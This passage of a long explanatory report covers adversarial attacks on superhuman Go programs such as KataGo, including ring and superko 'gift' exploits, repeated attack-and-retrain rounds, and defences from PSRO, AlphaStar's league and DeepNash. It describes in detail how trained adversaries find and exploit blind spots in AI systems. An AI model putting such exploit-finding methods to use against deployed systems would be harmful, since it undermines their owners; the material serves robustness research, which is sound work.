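### What the attack cost

Tseng and colleagues report a more dramatic result at the start of their paper, where further training with 8% as much computation as the defence raised the adversary's win rate against the defended program from 0% to 92%. They do not specify the defended program's network or number of visits there.

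The computation figures they list match the big adversary's attack on the May 2024 network. The unit is the GPU-day, which is one V100 graphics chip running for a day. Training the original adversary into the big one took 1,448 GPU-days, including the earlier work against the May 2023 network. KataGo's own training, from the last network without ring games to the May 2024 network, took about 18,400. The big adversary's training therefore used 7.9% as much computation as KataGo's. The same calculation for the continuous adversary gives 22%.

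The 92% must come from a test with less search, since the big adversary won only 75% at 4,096 visits. The test probably used 512 visits, because the adversary had to win 90% of its training games at that level before it moved up to 1,024.

The 8% also depends on what counts as the defence. The 18,400 GPU-days cover everything KataGo learned in that period, nearly all of it from games unrelated to rings. If 0.3% of the games started from rings, and they took about as much compute as other games, the ring training used only about 55 GPU-days. By that measure, the attack used about 26 times as much compute as the defence. Patching a known attack therefore takes little compute, as Tseng and colleagues also conclude. But the defender can patch an attack only after it appears, and the attacker can then look for another one.

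### Repeating the attacks by hand

Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten earlier programs with rings, learned the new attacks too. The continuous adversary's method was hard to copy, and Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Pelrine won with a double threat. Black's move 277 threatened to cut off a tail of white stones and also filled a liberty of the ring. KataGo gave up the tail and then had one last chance to save the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring as well.

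The big adversary's method was much easier. Pelrine used it to beat the same network on the third attempt, this time at 4,096 visits. The main difficulty was making the inside group large, but not so large that KataGo could invade it or link the ring to its other stones.

KataGo could have stopped any of these ring attacks by capturing the adversary's group inside the ring before the ring died. Those groups have few liberties and cannot escape. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur would defend correctly almost every time, so the repaired networks still fail their standard of human robustness.

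### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks unrelated to rings. They trained an early version of the original adversary, from before it had discovered rings, against the December 2023 network. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones when doing so brings a dead group back to life.

The trick depends on positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones:

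1. KataGo has a single stone inside the area of a dead enemy group. It adds a second stone next to the first, although the adversary can capture both.
2. The adversary captures the two stones with one move.
3. KataGo wants to capture that new stone by playing where its first stone stood. But this would restore the board exactly as it was before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
4. The adversary uses its next turn to complete a second eye, and the dead group is now permanently alive.

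The gift makes no sense under any version of the rule. Situational superko would allow KataGo to recapture, because this would restore the original position with the adversary to move instead of KataGo. But the result would be the same as if KataGo had passed.

KataGo could also get around the ban by first making a threat elsewhere that the adversary has to answer. This would change the board and make the recapture legal, so the attack works best when KataGo has few such threats.

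In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 263, the adversary made one eye for a dead group at the top of the board, so KataGo's next offer would give the group a second eye. KataGo made that offer at move 344 and was still ahead afterwards. It made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost the game.

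This attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits. The damage comes only a few moves after the gift, so a little extra search in the right place reveals it. In a ring attack, many more moves can pass between the decisive mistake and the capture.

Pelrine made the gift attack work against KataGo at one visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. The attack requires KataGo to rate the gift highly enough to play it without searching deeply into what follows. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those, and if there are none, it searches the local position more deeply and detects the danger. The adversary could create such positions at 512 visits by querying KataGo's network, which a human player could not do.

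KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and one of its inputs marks moves that the rule currently forbids. But when the gift is played, the recapture is still two moves away. The input helps only once the search reaches the position after the capture, so until then the network has to predict the problem without it.

The ring training probably did not cause this weakness, since older KataGo networks apparently had it too. The adversary did badly against those networks, but when Wu examined some of them, he found that they also misjudged positions from the gift games.

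Wu added gift positions to the training data in February 2024, along with the new rings. The gift adversary then lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. However, it had not been retrained against that network, and the new adversary that Tseng and colleagues did train against it used rings, so these results don't show whether a new gift attack would work.

### Too few rings, or the wrong lesson

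One explanation for the repair's limited success is that KataGo trained on too few ring-shaped groups, and too few kinds of them. Training reduces the average error over all positions, and an error that occurs in only a fraction of a percent of games barely affects that average. The first ring positions also reflected a single adversary's style of play. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The rapid drop from 65% to 3% shows that KataGo learns quickly from the right examples.

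The other explanation is that KataGo learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common. The best evidence is the big adversary, which trained against the May 2024 network but also beat older networks of the same design. It won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the continuous adversary, which had trained against that network, won 27%. Large rings had therefore been a weakness all along, and neither a year of ring games nor the positions that stopped the continuous adversary had removed it.

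To a Go player, these attacks are variations on one trick, and someone who can stop the original can stop the others. KataGo had probably played tens of thousands of ring games by May 2024 and still could not reliably stop the variations. If Wu is right that the network counts the same liberties twice around a ring, the extra games may have taught it exceptions for familiar rings without correcting the double counting. Nobody has checked this by examining the internals of the repaired networks.

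KataGo's results against the original adversary show that it did more than memorise positions. It seems to have learned to handle rings similar to those in its training, but not rings that are much larger or have a different group inside.

Both explanations could be true, because training on a narrow set of examples does little to push a network toward a general rule. KataGo's training history can't be used to separate them, because the number of ring games, their variety, the network's design and its total training all changed between May 2023 and May 2024. A cleaner experiment would hold the number of ring games fixed, vary the size and location of the rings, and test the network on a kind of ring absent from its training. Tseng and colleagues instead used much more ring training, in a separate program that trained against one new ring adversary after another.

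## Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

This program began as the KataGo network of June 2022, which had never trained on ring positions. Tseng and colleagues trained it to beat the original ring adversary, then retrained the adversary to beat the improved program. They ran this cycle nine times, hoping to exhaust the possible attacks.

### The procedure

Each round has four steps:

1. The defender continues training from the previous round's network. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
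2. Training stops when the defender's win rate against that adversary levels off. The researchers then pick a saved version by hand, preferring one from a stretch in which the win rate stayed high.
3. They freeze the defender and continue training the adversary against it by victim-play, usually giving the defender more visits as the adversary improves.
4. The adversary stops when it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or runs out of its compute budget. It then becomes the opponent for the next round.

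The defender learns only from its own moves when it plays the adversary, so those games yield half as much policy data as self-play. They made up about 10% of the total. In trial runs, the network often lost much of its ordinary strength when the share was 20% or more, and it improved more slowly against the adversary when the share was 5% or less.

This procedure had the defender play full games against the adversary, whereas KataGo's main run used seeded starts. Full games are a less efficient way to practise the critical moves, but they don't require anyone to find and select positions.

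| Round | Defender's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

### Every adversary against every defender

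Tseng and colleagues also played every adversary against every defender. With at least 16 visits, a defender usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. At 256 visits, it quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary. The defenders' training window was large enough to hold the games from every earlier round, which probably kept them from forgetting the old attacks.

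The defenders rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though each faced a frozen opponent that plays ordinary Go badly. In the first round, the win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and the researchers trained for another 47 GPU-days in the hope of reaching 100%. In the ninth round, it stayed near 97% at 300 visits for the whole run. With very little search, the defenders still lost often.

The adversaries usually beat both the defender they had trained against and older ones. By the end of a round, an adversary's training window no longer contained games from the previous round, so its current attack must have worked on the older defenders too.

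The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly once the defender had 16 or more visits. The ninth adversary later beat every defender in the series, even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier failures don't show that the defender had become robust. Tseng and colleagues think the three weak adversaries had got stuck refining a mediocre attack.

The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final defender when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the adversary had never trained against an opponent using more than 512. In one game on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary completed a diamond of four stones by move 39. The defender, using 65,536 visits, had closed a ring around the diamond by move 80. The adversary finished surrounding the ring at move 193, when the ring was already lost, and captured it at move 231.

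All nine adversaries captured rings, but they differed mainly in what they put inside. The first used a small living group and the second a very large one. The fourth, fifth and sixth staked out territory and let the defender invade it, so that the defender itself cut off the inside group and closed the ring. The seventh and eighth built kos into the inside group. The defender had to learn to stop these variations one by one.

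There is some evidence that the early rounds taught the defender something more general. Tseng and colleagues tested the defenders from successive rounds against the continuous adversary, which had been trained against KataGo's main run. None of these defenders had trained against it. They got steadily better at stopping it through the fourth round, then improved no further. The later rounds mostly used adversaries that were weak against a defender using a lot of search, and the researchers doubt that a defender can learn much from them.

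The continuous adversary won 5% of its games against the final defender. The ninth adversary, which had not trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, beat it in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Many rounds of training against live opponents may therefore protect more broadly than starting a small share of training games from seeded positions, but the networks and the amounts of adversary training differed too much for a fair comparison.

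### Attackers from outside the series

An outside attacker would not have the eight earlier adversaries to build on. To imitate such an attacker, Tseng and colleagues took a version of the original adversary from before it had discovered rings and trained it against only the final defender. It still discovered rings, and after training with less than 5% of the compute the defender had used in total, it won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

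The atari adversary is named for leaving many of its own stones in atari. It leads the defender into building a ring that contains bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones separated by a gap one point wide. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play the other. In a game from the project's page, the adversary began threatening these joints at move 217. The defender answered at moves 218 and 220, and each answer filled one of the ring's liberties. At move 222 the defender made a fatal mistake, and the adversary captured the whole ring on the next move. The defender could have saved itself by capturing some of the adversary's stones in atari.

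A second outside attacker started from the finished ring adversary. It opened each game by passing several times, for reasons that are not clear. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The extra passes depend on a default setting that stops KataGo from passing in reply and winning immediately. Changing the setting defeats this adversary when it plays Black, though the researchers expect training with the other setting would have produced a different attack.

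At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo's exploitability was at least about 0.95. For the final defender, the ninth adversary's 59% win rate gives a lower bound of only 0.18. At 512 visits, where the defender is also superhuman, the passing adversary's 91% win rate gives a lower bound of 0.82. These results suggest that the defended program is much safer than the original when run with plenty of search, but only a little safer when run quickly.

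Even the first user is relying on attackers not to find what the ninth adversary found. A stalled training run is poor evidence that they won't, because the original ring adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked against high search. A strong player is also not necessarily a good starting point for an attacker. When the researchers started an adversary from KataGo's own network, its win rate against KataGo stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

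### Why attack costs both more and less than defence

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and retraining the defenders took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. The atari adversary needed less than 5% as much compute as the defender, but this is a different comparison and doesn't contradict the ratio.

The 5% figure is the atari adversary's 1,401 GPU-days divided by the 28,296 GPU-days used to produce the final defender. About 21,700 of those went into training the KataGo network that the procedure started from. The defence itself, meaning the original adversary, the next eight adversaries and the nine rounds of retraining, took the remaining 6,600. The atari adversary used about 21% as much compute as the defence, and five times as much as the 282 GPU-days of retraining.

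The 26% that Tseng and colleagues give for the ninth adversary also includes the compute used to train the earlier adversaries it was built from. Someone who already had the eighth adversary would have needed only the last 1,005 GPU-days, or 3.6% of the defender's total, to train the ninth.

An average round of retraining took only 31 GPU-days, but a defender who wants to stop attacks before anyone uses them also has to find them, which takes nearly all the compute. An attacker needs only one attack that works, while the defender has to find every kind that the network responds to differently, and at least one kind remained after nine rounds.

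*Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the project, describes the new attacks as harder to find than those on an undefended KataGo. This seems true at high search but not at low search. After 500 GPU-days of training, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of its games against the final defender at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network.

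The defence also made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network won 66% of its games against the final defender, which was rated 107 Elo lower. The defender was still more than 1,100 Elo above the highest human rating, and by the KataGo developers' estimate, less than doubling its search would make up the difference. Training on games against adversaries may not account for all of the lost strength, because the researchers also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training, including handicap games and varied komi.

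### Policy-space response oracles

The nine-round procedure gives the defender one new opponent at a time. Several other methods train against a whole population of opponents, and some have a mathematical guarantee involving a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

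*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each player keeps a growing set of complete strategies. The method plays these strategies against each other, records the results in a table and uses it to calculate a mixture of strategies for each player, such as the table's equilibrium. Reinforcement learning then trains a new strategy against the opponent's mixture and adds it to the set, and the process repeats.

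In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players know only rock. The best response is paper, so they add paper to their strategies. In the game limited to rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Once they have all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new strategy can improve on it. A player who trained only against the latest opponent would cycle through the three forever.

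If every best response is exact, this process always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player game with a finite number of strategies, though it may have to add every strategy first. PSRO instead uses whatever response reinforcement learning finds. According to *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022), this step needs a lot of data and may not find a good response in complex tasks. The guarantee still holds as long as the players keep adding new strategies, according to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), but Go has so many possible strategies that the guarantee has little practical value. The guarantees do not hold with more than two players, or when the players' interests are not directly opposed (*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, 2019).

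Training only against the latest opponent is a special case of PSRO. The nine-round procedure is close to this case, but it also mixes in self-play and games from earlier rounds. Its fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries were weak, and the same problem can occur in PSRO. When the search for a best response fails, the defender has little to learn from and keeps its weakness.

Lanctot and colleagues raise a second problem: strategies that respond only to equilibrium play may not cope with parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. A ring attack that begins with dozens of bad moves could easily lead to such a part. They address this by giving every strategy in the set some minimum chance of being the opponent, but this can help only once the set contains something like the attack.

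The experiments measured exploitability exactly in Leduc poker, a six-card game. This is a harder test than any new attack, because the calculation finds the best possible opponent. PSRO improved quickly at first, then levelled off at a higher exploitability than neural fictitious self-play, a method that trains against an average of past strategies. However, PSRO was better at beating fixed, weaker opponents.

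In a laser-tag game, programs from separate training runs played against each other. Programs trained together in the ordinary way scored 34% less, on average, against an unfamiliar opponent than against their training partner, and 72% less on a larger map. A faster, approximate version of PSRO cut these drops to 5.5% and 15%. The unfamiliar opponents had not trained to exploit anyone, though, so the experiment tested generalisation rather than resistance to attack.

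The computation required remains an obstacle in recent work. Each new strategy has to play the existing ones to fill in the payoff table, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these simulated games as the method's largest use of computation. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) starts from approximate best responses because the full game is too large to handle. Reducing the computation per round would matter for Go, where the search for new attacks took most of the compute, but it would not by itself show that a program can withstand a new attack.

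### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build armies in real time and see only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how AlphaStar learned in a league that included opponents trained only to find weaknesses.

The league trained twelve programs at once. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, played against themselves and against saved copies of all the programs in the league. Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and six league exploiters looked for strategies to beat the league as a whole. When an exploiter succeeded or ran out of time, the league saved a copy of it. The league then reset main exploiters to a network trained on human games, and did the same to league exploiters a quarter of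 the time. Over 44 days, the league accumulated almost 900 players.

Main agents met difficult opponents more often. If x is the agent's win rate against an opponent, that opponent's weight in the draw is

f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

where p sets how strongly the draw favours hard opponents. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats 30% of the time is 49 times as likely to appear as one it beats 90% of the time. A rare but effective exploit therefore keeps coming back until the agent can handle it, whereas a uniform draw from hundreds of players would almost ignore it.

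Exploiters used about three-quarters of this compute, since they made up nine of the twelve programs and each program had the same hardware. In smaller experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693 Elo, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824.

The theory behind the league covers a simpler method, in which the program learns a best response to a uniform mixture of all its past strategies. In two-player zero-sum games, that mixture converges to an equilibrium. Vinyals and colleagues present their weighted sampling of opponents as an approximation to playing for the worst case, so there is reason to expect robustness, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

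AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it and prepare for a rematch, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do "not directly measure" how exploitable it is under repeated play. The main agents also improved against 17 programs that the researchers had trained to follow particular human strategies and kept out of the training league, but those programs had not trained against AlphaStar either.

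The main exploiters came closest to a fresh attack, because they repeatedly started over against the current agents. They did worse over time in a tournament among all the league's players, which Vinyals and colleagues interpreted as a sign of growing robustness. But each exploiter had limited time to train, and its target kept changing. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, reported that exploiters given specific goals became much better at finding weaknesses, so the original exploiters had probably missed some.

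### DeepNash

DeepNash, another DeepMind program, relies on a changed learning rule instead of added opponents. It plays Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the other. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes its method, which is designed to stop self-play from circling an equilibrium without reaching it.

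The method penalizes each player for deviating from a reference policy. If a player chooses an action with probability π and the reference policy gives it probability π_ref, the player's reward falls by η log(π/π_ref), where η sets the size of the penalty. The opponent's reward changes in the opposite direction. Learning with these altered rewards converges to a single point, which becomes the new reference policy, and the process repeats.

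Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. With a reference policy of 99.9% heads, the first round settles with one player choosing heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Over further rounds, both converge to 50%.

The proof of convergence covers small games like this one. For Stratego, a neural network has to approximate each step, and the researchers then remove its unlikely moves and obvious mistakes. They describe the result as an approximate equilibrium that resists exploitation. Checking this directly would require computing the best response to DeepNash, which they call intractable.

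The reported results for DeepNash are instead from games against people and existing programs. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games over two weeks on Gravon, an online games site, and reached third place in its rankings. It also won more than 97% of its games against older Stratego programs, none of which it had played against in training. Results like these are weak evidence about worst-case play, because KataGo had an even better record against people before anyone trained an adversary against it.

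Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO or DeepNash's method might discover ring attacks and train the weakness away. Neither method is clearly suited to this. DeepNash plays without search, and its learning rule mainly addresses games with hidden information, where a good player has to be unpredictable. Go has no hidden information, and the ring weakness seems to come from misjudging the board rather than from predictable play. A rule that prevents cycling does not ensure that training reaches the positions where the program makes this mistake.

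### Population training against fresh attackers

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested a population defence by training new adversaries against the finished program. It used two small games, laser tag on a grid and Simple Push, in which an aggressor has to work out from a defender's movements which of two landmarks is the real target.

The program to be defended trains against n opponents, all with the same design and goal but different random starting parameters. The opponents are not rewarded for differing from one another, unlike the programs in Zahavy and colleagues' chess team. Training alternates between the program and its opponents, and each opponent trains for as long as the program does, so the method takes n + 1 times as much training as a single program. It is meant to reach an equilibrium, but there is no proof that it does.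 Czempin and Gleave argue that a new adversary will probably resemble one of the many opponents the program has already faced.

The researchers trained five programs for each setting and attacked each with three new adversaries. In laser tag, an adversary started beating an ordinary self-play program after, on average, less than 60% as much training as that program had received. Against a program that had trained with 80 opponents, it needed almost twice as long. This stronger defense took 81 times as much training, and adversaries that kept training still eventually won on average.

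Some self-play programs, however, resisted attack without any special defence, and the adversaries' average results against them got worse with further training. By the end, self-play looked more robust than the population defence, although Czempin and Gleave suspect the adversaries' training had become unstable.

In Simple Push, training against two opponents was enough to defend the program. To do better than those opponents had, a new adversary needed at least as much training as the program, and even twice as much gave it only a small advantage. Training against more opponents, up to 16, did not clearly help further. The weakness was partly artificial, since attacks worked only after the researchers added a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless signals. A little variety among the opponents may have been enough to teach the program to ignore these signals.

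Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents a defence needs may depend more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many positions it has. Simple Push has only a handful of strategies. Go's ring attacks look like one strategy to a person, which would make them easy to defend against, but the nine rounds suggest that they work as many different strategies against the network. Training against any number of opponents that all capture the same kind of ring could therefore leave the network vulnerable to other kinds.

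## Whether the network design or the amount of search is to blame

Training on more ring games can solve the problem only if the network can learn what all rings have in common. The first programs to lose to the ring attack all used convolutional networks, and Wu suspected that this design was the cause. Tseng and colleagues tested his idea by building a strong Go program without convolutions.

### Local rules and large rings

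A convolutional network processes the board in layers. In a typical layer, the new numbers for a point depend only on the previous layer's numbers for that point and its eight neighbours. Information therefore moves one point per layer, so in a plain convolutional network a stone on one edge needs 18 layers to affect the opposite edge.

A convolutional network can judge most groups by passing information from stone to stone. Wu's double-counting hypothesis describes one such local rule, which convolutions may make the network more likely to learn.

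Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use a mechanism called attention. It lets every layer combine information directly from any parts of the board, not just neighbouring points, and the network learns which parts matter. If convolutions cause the mistake, a transformer should be able to avoid it.

### A Go program without convolutions

Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images. It divides the 19x19 board, padded to 20x20, into 100 patches of 2x2 points. The final network had 16 layers and 29 million parameters. It kept KataGo's inputs and output layers, so only the middle of the network was new.

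The program learned from scratch by self-play. The researchers began with a 4-layer network, then moved to 8 and 16 layers, first training each larger network on the games of the smaller ones. None of the games came from a convolutional network, so the program could not have picked up a convolutional network's mistakes from them. It also trained without KataGo's custom starting positions, including the ring positions.

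Training took 563 GPU-days, less than 3% of what KataGo's June 2022 network took. The resulting network needed a lot of search to play well. With 32,768 visits a move it had an estimated rating of 3863, just below the highest human rating, and with 65,536 it reached 3974. KataGo's December 2023 network plays about as well with 64 visits.

It also won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes how Ryan Li won the other game by steering the game into the flying dagger, the complicated opening that KataGo had practised from seeded positions. Li agreed to avoid that opening in a rematch and lost. This is only one game, but it suggests that a self-play program without the seeded positions still has trouble with the flying dagger, whatever its design.

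The transformer was vulnerable to rings too. The original ring adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. That share is small but notable, because this adversary loses to amateurs. After 409 GPU-days of further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 2,048 visits.

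In one of those games, the adversary finished the inside group by move 49, and the transformer closed a ring around it at move 248. The transformer captured the inside group at move 255, which is the standard defence, but the adversary then played back into the space and built another group there. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer without computer help when it was using 65,536 visits per move.

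Training the adversary took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer, and the extra 409 GPU-days alone equalled 73% of the transformer's training compute. The result therefore gives little indication of how much compute it would take to attack a transformer trained for as long as KataGo.

### What the experiment rules out

Convolutions are not necessary for the weakness, since a network without them developed it independently. The two designs might still fail for different reasons. The tuned attack does look different from earlier ones, with small inside groups and a very crowded board.

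As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a 10-layer convolutional network with similar self-play settings. The adversary tuned against the transformer also often beat this network, so the attack probably exploits something the two networks have in common. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more resistant at equal strength.

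Making the transformer slightly deeper seems unlikely to help. If its 16 layers were too few to follow a ring around the whole board, it should do much better on small boards, where rings are shorter. But its adversary also won on 13x13 boards, and the researchers constructed a ring on an 11x11 board that the transformer misjudged with 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would help.

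### Mixing the two designs

A hybrid network did considerably better in a separate experiment. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one that alternated convolutional and transformer blocks, with three transformer blocks among the ten. (This Wu is Tai-Lin Wu, not KataGo's creator.) Both networks learned from the same million games between strong human amateurs.

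Each network then played 720 games against the original ring adversary, 30 from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of them and the hybrid lost 23.9%. Both networks had trained on the same games, so this is good evidence that design affects how often a network makes the mistake.

The hybrid still did not evaluate rings reliably. Ju and colleagues had each network predict who would own the stones at the end of the game, from +1 for Black to −1 for White. A confident wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, while always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. The convolutional network averaged 2.58, so it was often confidently wrong. The hybrid averaged 1.07, no better than always predicting 0. Its predictions were probably right for some rings and badly wrong for others.

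Transformer blocks also helped with ladders, which are chases that zigzag across the board and depend on stones far away. A small add-on trained to predict a ladder's outcome from the network's internal activity was right 80% of the time with the hybrid and 59% with the convolutional network. So the hybrid's advantage on rings may come from a general ability to connect distant parts of the board.

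Nobody trained a fresh adversary against the hybrid, however. KataGo's repaired networks also did well against the original adversary, then lost to new ones.

### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo switched to transformers in the summer of 2026. Its release notes describe them as generally much stronger than the older networks for the same amount of computation. AI Sensei, a service that analyses players' games, adopted the strongest one and reported better analysis at about the same speed, "with fewer misreads in complicated fights". In September, KataGo's developers wrote that training was "fast and healthy" and that the transformers were probably not yet as strong as they should be.

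These reports show that transformers are not simply bad at Go. The 2024 program was weak for its amount of search, but it had little training. A copy of the same design that learned from KataGo's games was an estimated 277 Elo stronger.

None of the announcements mentions ring-shaped groups, and there appears to be no published attack on the new networks. Fewer misreads in ordinary fights would not show whether the new networks still misread ring-shaped groups, since the older networks also read most fights extremely well. A fair test would give an old and a new KataGo network the same ring games, then train a fresh adversary against each with the same amount of computation.

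### Why looking further ahead may not help

Search can correct a network's mistake when it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. In a ring attack, the network may rate the ring as safe in every position until the stones are captured, and averaging those wrong estimates doesn't correct the error.

Suppose the network values the position at +0.9 for the ring's owner before the ring is captured and −0.9 afterwards. If 10 of 1,000 visits reach the capture, the average value is still 0.88. Once some visits have reached the capture, the search eventually corrects itself, because it also looks for the opponent's best moves and those visits lead it to explore the capturing line more.

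The number of visits needed to find a capture grows very quickly with its distance. As a rough illustration, suppose 30% of visits at each step go to the critical move. If the capture is four moves away, 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of the visits reach it, about four out of 512. If it is twelve moves away, only one visit in 1.9 million reaches it, so even a search of 65,536 visits would probably miss it. A real search changes these shares as it runs, and the policy may give the critical moves far less than 30%.

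### How quickly each attack fades

The attacks on KataGo are consistent with this. The table converts each attack's win rates at two levels of search into Elo differences and shows how much Elo the attacked program gained each time its visits doubled.

| Attack | Program under attack | Visits compared | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | Final nine-round defender | 4,096 and 65,536 | 30 Elo |
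| Big adversary | KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 and 65,536 | 37 Elo |
| Original ring adversary | KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 and 10 million | about 40 Elo |
| Continuous adversary | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 and 65,536 | 70 Elo |
| Atari adversary | Final nine-round defender | 512 and 4,096 | 268 Elo |
| Passing adversary | Final nine-round defender | 512 and 4,096 | 304 Elo |

KataGo's developers estimate that doubling the program's speed adds 150 to 250 Elo in ordinary play. The benefit shrinks at high levels of search, but the vision transformer still gained 111 Elo when its visits rose from 32,768 to 65,536. Extra search added much less than that against the first four attacks. Tseng and colleagues likewise found that a program needs more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself.

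All six attacks use rings, so the shape alone doesn't determine how much search helps. The delay between the last mistake and the capture may matter more. In the sample games described earlier, the atari adversary made its capture one move after the fatal mistake, the continuous adversary seven moves after the last chance to escape, and the ninth-round adversary at least 38 moves after the ring was lost. The longer the delay, the less extra search helped, though one game for each attack is only suggestive evidence.

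The quickly fading attacks still win games when the adversary searches less. The adversary used 600 visits in matches where the program under attack had 512, so its wins might have come simply from searching more. Tseng and colleagues tested this by reducing the adversary's search. The gift, atari and passing adversaries still won 13% to 29% of their games with no search, and 55% to 91% with 64 visits. These adversaries had found real misjudgements, though a deeper search can catch them.

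One reader discussing these results online described the gift and atari attacks as a horizon problem. The adversary pushes the collapse so far into the future that the network doesn't detect it, and the network may then give the critical moves such low probabilities that the search needs an enormous number of visits to find them. This explains how the value and policy can fail together, with the value missing the danger and the policy steering the search away from it. The explanation fits the ring attacks, which fade slowly as search increases, even better than the gift and atari attacks, which a moderate amount of search defeats.

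Even a horizon problem arises only if the network misjudges the position where the search stops. An amateur doesn't have to read 38 moves ahead to see that a surrounded ring is running out of liberties. Making up for that missing knowledge with search takes a lot of computation. If the May 2024 network kept gaining 37 Elo per doubling of visits, it would need about two billion visits a move to cut the big adversary's wins to 5%. At the speed of the earlier network, which took over an hour for ten million visits, each move would take more than a week.

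### Self-play as the remaining suspect

Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutions as the cause and consider self-play a likely candidate. In self-play, the AI always faces an equal that judges positions the same way, which may discourage exploration and let both sides settle on a rule for judging groups that fails on rings.

The transformer's training history supports this explanation. Its vulnerability appeared early and showed no sign of declining as the program got stronger. When the researchers switched to a larger network with random starting parameters, the vulnerability dropped, then quickly returned as the new network trained on the old games. Since the new network inherited no parameters, the weakness must have come from the games or from the way the network learned from them. However, a very weak network may also escape the trap because it doesn't play well enough to build the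 ring.

The experiment by Ju and colleagues is evidence that the mistake can arise without self-play. Their convolutional network learned only from games between people and still lost most of its games from the ring openings. Those players did not share one network's blind spots, but large rings in danger are rare in human games too. A shortage of instructive examples may therefore be enough to cause the mistake, and self-play may be one way to create that shortage. However, a network trained on human games is much weaker than KataGo, so it may have lost some games for other reasons.

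The retraining results are harder to explain by a lack of training pressure alone. In the nine-round procedure, the defender faced opponents that exploited its misjudgments of rings, yet it still learned the variations largely one at a time. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be deep learning more generally. Training may more easily adjust a network's answers for familiar rings than teach it the concept that covers them all.

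Self-play could still be to blame, because the adversarial training may have come too late. The nine-round defender started from a network that had already played millions of games against itself, and ring games made up only a small part of its later training. A program trained against varied and hostile opponents from the beginning might never learn the faulty rule. Nobody has trained a superhuman Go program that way and then attacked it with a new adversary, so this explanation is untested.

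## Tests in games with known perfect play

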